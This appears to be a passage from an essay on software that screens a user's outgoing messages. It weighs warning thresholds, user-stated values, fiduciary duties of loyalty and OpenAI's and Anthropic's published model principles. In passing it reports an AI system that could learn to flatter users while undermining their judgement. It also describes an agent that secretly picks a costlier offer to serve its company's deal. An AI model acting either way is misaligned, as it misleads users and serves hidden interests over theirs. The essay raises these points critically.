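Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) suggests that users' approval can be misleading. The company analysed 1.5 million conversations with its AI, Claude, for how often it undermined people's own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgement. A system that learned only from those ratings could therefore get worse at protecting people's judgement while appearing to please them more.

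Developers can reduce the problem by giving less weight to a choice a user made within a second, and more to one she later reversed. They could also have the phone pick a few accepted rewrites at random and ask her the next day which version she prefers. If her answers differed a lot from her taps, the software should stop learning from the taps. The phone would have to keep those drafts overnight, so she should agree to this first.

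### Values the user endorses on reflection

While she is calm, Maria could instead write down what she wants, for example, "Tell me if I'm about to insult someone in my family. Ignore swearing. Never change my words." A language model can apply an instruction like this directly, and she can reread and correct it.

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) takes the idea much further, proposing language models that each imitate one person's values and preferences, which they learn partly by asking that person questions. The aim is to amplify the person without replacing them. If such a model worked, it could handle situations that Maria's three sentences don't cover.

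It could also bring paternalism back. A model may correctly predict what Maria would want after a night's sleep, but she hasn't made that decision yet, and software that acts on the prediction overrules the choice she is making now.

The wording of the questions can also affect the answers. Nearly everyone would say yes to "Would you like to be kinder?", but fewer might agree to "Would you like your phone to question your messages?" People may also endorse an ideal without wanting to be held to it every day. A good question would therefore describe a particular message that would trigger a warning and mention that some warnings would be false alarms.

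The writer's considered instructions have the best claim to set the standard for warnings meant to help her, because her own good is at stake. The software can infer details from her behaviour, such as which nicknames are jokes. She should be able to change her instructions at any time, unless she has deliberately locked them for a short period.

### When a warning is worth showing

Wherever the standard comes from, the software has to turn it into a decision about a particular draft. A simple rule weighs what a warning is likely to achieve against the nuisance it is likely to cause. Let:

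- p be the chance that the message is harmful;
- H be the harm it would do;
- e be the share of harmful messages that a warning fixes;
- c be the cost of a needless warning.

If the message is harmful, a warning prevents e × H of harm on average. If it is harmless, the warning costs c. A warning is worth showing when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

p × e × H > (1 − p) × c

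Moving all the terms with p to one side gives p × (c + eH) > c, and therefore:

p > c / (c + eH)

The simplest unit is one needless warning, so c = 1. If H = 20, sending one harmful message is as bad as seeing 20 needless warnings. The best available figure for e is 17%, the share of prompts that led Twitter users to withdraw or soften a tweet. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 0.17 × 20), or about 0.23. If H = 5, it rises to about 0.54.

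A developer can't compare a toxicity score directly with this threshold, because p is the chance that a message is harmful in ordinary use. In the earlier base-rate example, only 18% of the detector's flags were correct, whatever scores the flagged messages had. The developer would first have to measure how often messages with a given score are harmful on ordinary phones.

The rule can also test that detector as a whole. Over a year, its 363 false alarms would do Maria 363 units of harm, while its 82 correct warnings would prevent about 82 × 0.17 × 20 = 279 units, so she would be better off without it. The two totals would be equal only if H were about 26. The developer could improve the result by showing only the flags most likely to be correct.

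As people get used to warnings, e falls. If it dropped to 5%, the threshold for H = 20 would rise from 0.23 to 0.50. So when someone starts ignoring warnings, the software should show fewer of them, although a designer may be tempted to make them larger and harder to dismiss.

The formula slightly overstates the value of warnings because it applies c only to warnings about harmless messages. If c applies to every warning, the condition becomes p > c / (eH). The threshold is then about 0.29 for H = 20. For H = 5 it is above 1, so no warning is worth showing.

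Blocking a message calls for more caution than showing a warning, because losing a harmless message is far worse than dismissing a notice. If that loss is as bad as 50 needless warnings, then c = 50. For a block that always works (e = 1), with H = 20, the threshold is then 50 / 70, or about 0.71. With c = 1, it would be about 0.05. Even above the higher threshold, Feinberg would reject the block if it amounted to hard paternalism.

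### Two people, two thresholds

People with different values will get different thresholds from the same formula. In the table, e is 0.17 throughout.

| Person | Cost of a needless warning (c) | Harm of a bad message (H) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, who dreads family rows | 1 | 20 | 0.23 |
| Her oldest friend, who thinks most insults blow over | 1 | 5 | 0.54 |
| A colleague who dreads rows but hates interruptions | 4 | 20 | 0.54 |

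Suppose each of them types a sarcastic complaint that has a 40% chance of being harmful. The software should warn Maria and leave the other two alone. If the vendor set one threshold of 0.35 for everybody, Maria would miss some warnings she wants, and the other two would see some they don't want.

The friend and the colleague have the same threshold for different reasons, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of H to c. Software that learned from their behaviour would probably treat them alike. But a quieter notice could make warnings worthwhile for the colleague by making them less disruptive, while the friend would still see little to gain from most of them. The company could tell the two apart only by asking them.

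### Who decides how much harm to others counts

Maria can decide how much she minds a family row or a lost friendship, but much of the harm may fall on her brother. Suppose an insult would do 5 units of harm to her and 15 to him. If she counts only the harm to herself, her threshold for a warning is 54%, and a message with a 40% chance of being harmful passes without one. Counting the harm to her brother as well lowers the threshold to 23%, so the software warns her about the same message.

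Maria might well count her brother's feelings because she loves him, but a man harassing his former partner might give her suffering no weight. His H would be 0 and his threshold 1, so no warning would ever appear. The people most likely to hurt someone would then have the least screening, because they had set the value themselves.

Letting the recipient choose the number doesn't solve the problem either. A politician who hated criticism could put the harm of each complaint at 1,000, which would give a threshold of about 0.006, so almost every letter from a voter would trigger a warning. Someone other than the two parties has to set limits, and a legislature has a better claim to do so than a phone maker. The law already distinguishes a threat from an insult, and courts can hear both sides.

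For lesser harms, Maria's brother could filter his incoming messages with a tool like DIY-MOD. He might then reply to a milder message than the one Maria sent, so the filter should show when it has changed a message and let him see the original.

### Personalisation within limits

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), by Kirk and colleagues, sets out the benefits and risks of language models that learn from each user's feedback, and proposes a policy with three tiers of restrictions and requirements. National and supranational rules set the outer limits, organisations such as the model's provider can add their own rules, and users can tailor the model within both.

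On Maria's phone, the law would determine what, if anything, the software must do about threats. The phone maker could decline to suggest slurs, and Maria would then decide whether she wants comments on her tone. The main advantage over unlimited personalisation is that a racist forum could not use the third tier (the user's choices) to undo the first (the law).

The main objection is that the scheme depends on who sets the outer limits and how much those limits forbid. A phone maker could use the middle tier to forbid so much that users had nothing left to choose, and a repressive government could do the same with the first tier. Kirk and colleagues discuss how hard such a policy would be to implement and enforce. For screening, one safeguard would be to require a published reason for every limit that users can't change, including whom it protects.

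### Duties of loyalty

A company can obey limits on personalisation and still serve its own interests. Lawyers and doctors are fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed making digital companies "information fiduciaries" with duties of loyalty, confidentiality and care towards their users. Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* describes the idea as highly influential and reports that state and federal lawmakers were considering it.

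*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) extends the idea to AI agents, using the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $450 and at $425 but picks the more expensive offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed, just as Maria wouldn't know about a suggestion her keyboard had withheld.

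Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* proposes that both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent should be fiduciaries, particularly where the stakes are high. They would have to act in the user's best interests within the task she has delegated, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, makes a similar case for conversational agents and wants designers to treat fiduciary duty as a guiding principle, so that it influences product design as well as lawsuits.

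What loyalty requires of a keyboard depends heavily on the words "within the task". If Maria has asked it only to help her type, a loyal keyboard would not withhold "iMessage isn't working" to spare the phone maker embarrassment. Loyalty would not obviously permit it to comment on her tone, because she never asked for help with that. A scam warning is a harder case, since a loyal human typist would surely mention that the number didn't belong to the bank.

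Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tested an AI agent's loyalty on 47 scenarios and reports the same difficulty, a tension between the duty to carry out the user's task faithfully and the duty to stay within its scope. The researchers chose the scenarios by hand and tested a stand-in for the agents they have in mind, and they warn against treating the pass rates as general evidence.

The best-known objection comes from Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They doubt that the proposal would adequately address insecure data, let alone market dominance and business models built on surveillance. They also fear it would make people complacent about the power of online platforms and lead them to give up on stronger regulation too early. A phone maker could be loyal to each of its users and still have more influence over how people write than any company should.

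A duty of loyalty to Maria also does little to protect her brother. A loyal assistant might help her find a crueller insult if she wants one. The duty therefore works best as a check on the company's self-interest, and a separate rule is needed to protect other people.

### Filters from third parties

Maria may not trust the phone maker to set the standard, however loyal it claims to be, and may not have time to write her own. She could then choose a filter from someone else, such as a charity for abuse survivors, a trade union or her church. The phone maker would allow her to install it, much as phones already accept other companies' keyboards.

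*Promptimizer* (2025) explains why people might want to share filters. Personal filters arose partly from criticism of moderation that applies the same standards to a whole platform, but users often have to build their own from scratch. People with a shared experience, such as disabled people or online creators, tend to face similar harms. The study's tool, Puffin, helps people write filters as prompts for a language model. Others could read and compare these prompts and choose the one that suits them.

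*Promptimizer* suggests cutting the cost of running a large language model on every comment by training a small classifier to imitate it for people who use the filter heavily. The classifier could also run on a phone, but its users could no longer read the rule it applied, so the provider should publish the original prompt beside it.

The main objection to third-party filters on drafts is that they could expose private writing to another organisation. A charity may have excellent judgement about abuse but poor computer security. The phone could prevent such exposure by running the filter on the device without network access, as iPhones do with third-party keyboards that lack Full Access. Users would still have to decide whom to trust, and many would probably keep whichever filter came first on the list.

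### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

Some writing tools run on general-purpose language models, whose developers have published their own principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Amanda Askell, with large contributions from Joe Carlsmith.

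OpenAI's new Model Spec discusses a case very close to Maria's outburst, in which a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. In the passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model may point this out and help the user think, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants would be "risking paternalism or worse".

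The constitution similarly asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest" and describes moralising as disrespectful. If Claude disagrees with how someone wants a task done, it can voice its concern but should still try to do it their way. The constitution also accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. Both documents would therefore allow a notice that Maria can dismiss, but they count against silently softening her message.

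OpenAI has changed how it describes autonomy. Its *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version refers to strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A designer could use the new wording to defend more unrequested warnings, since a warning may improve someone's understanding. But Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the difference may be small.

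Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue this goal on their own. On that view, a model should not tone down Maria's message merely because fewer insults would make the world nicer.

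For harm to third parties, the constitution distinguishes the people Claude acts for, called principals, from everyone else. If Maria asks Claude to help with her message, she is a principal and her brother is not. Claude should be considerate towards him without representing his interests, as it would towards the other side in a negotiation. Under OpenAI's Spec, as Newsroom America describes it, the model should consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and the circumstances of those affected. These principles are too general to settle whether an insult to a brother has an H of 5 or 20.

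Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with character. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, while judgement works better in unexpected situations. They favour rules where mistakes would be very serious. By that reasoning, a phone maker should use fixed, published rules to decide what to block or report, but could leave more to a model's judgement when the software only suggests a word.

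Both documents are still rules written by vendors. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that Anthropic's document borrows the authority of public law for a corporate product, and that being transparent about rules does not make them legitimate. Publishing the rules does have some value, because people can read and dispute them, which they could not do with Apple's phrase list until Kauffman decoded it. But both companies admit that their models don't always follow the documents.

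### Applying chat rules to software that nobody asked

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these principles largely for models that receive requests or tasks. Someone who types a question to a chatbot has chosen to involve it, and the model can infer from the question what kind of help they want. Maria makes no such request of her keyboard when she types a message to her brother.

Some of the constitution's guidance carries over. If a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Similarly, if Maria asks an assistant to correct her spelling, it could mention that she is about to send a password to a stranger. According to the constitution, a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want radical changes to its content. Changing "You lying bastard" to "I'm really hurt" during a spelling check would be that kind of mistake.

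Frequency makes the comparison less exact. A remark that helps once, in answer to a question, can become nagging when software checks 50 messages a day. A chat model's developer can also learn from the user's next reply whether the remark was welcome, while a keyboard's developer may see only that the user dismissed a notice.

Another problem is that the model also acts for the company that built the product. The constitution calls a company that builds a product on Claude an operator. A phone maker that built a tone checker this way would be an operator, and Claude should generally follow its unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. The constitution's example is an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. Users may not be able to see such instructions. Operators cannot remove some protections for users, but a phone maker would still have considerable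 room to apply a standard that Maria had never read.

Maria might not count as a user. The constitution recognises automated systems with no human user, and it treats documents an operator supplies as information. If a phone maker sent every draft through such a system, Maria's message could be one of those documents. Claude should still care about her wellbeing, but it would be working for the phone maker, and she would be in much the same position as her brother.

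A written standard for screening could close this gap by saying that the software acts for the writer, even if she hasn't asked it anything. It should also treat her silence as a reason to leave the draft alone, unless there is a serious danger she may not know about. The phone maker would have to write this standard itself, because a small toxicity classifier from another company falls outside both documents. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and says some specialised ones don't fully fit it.
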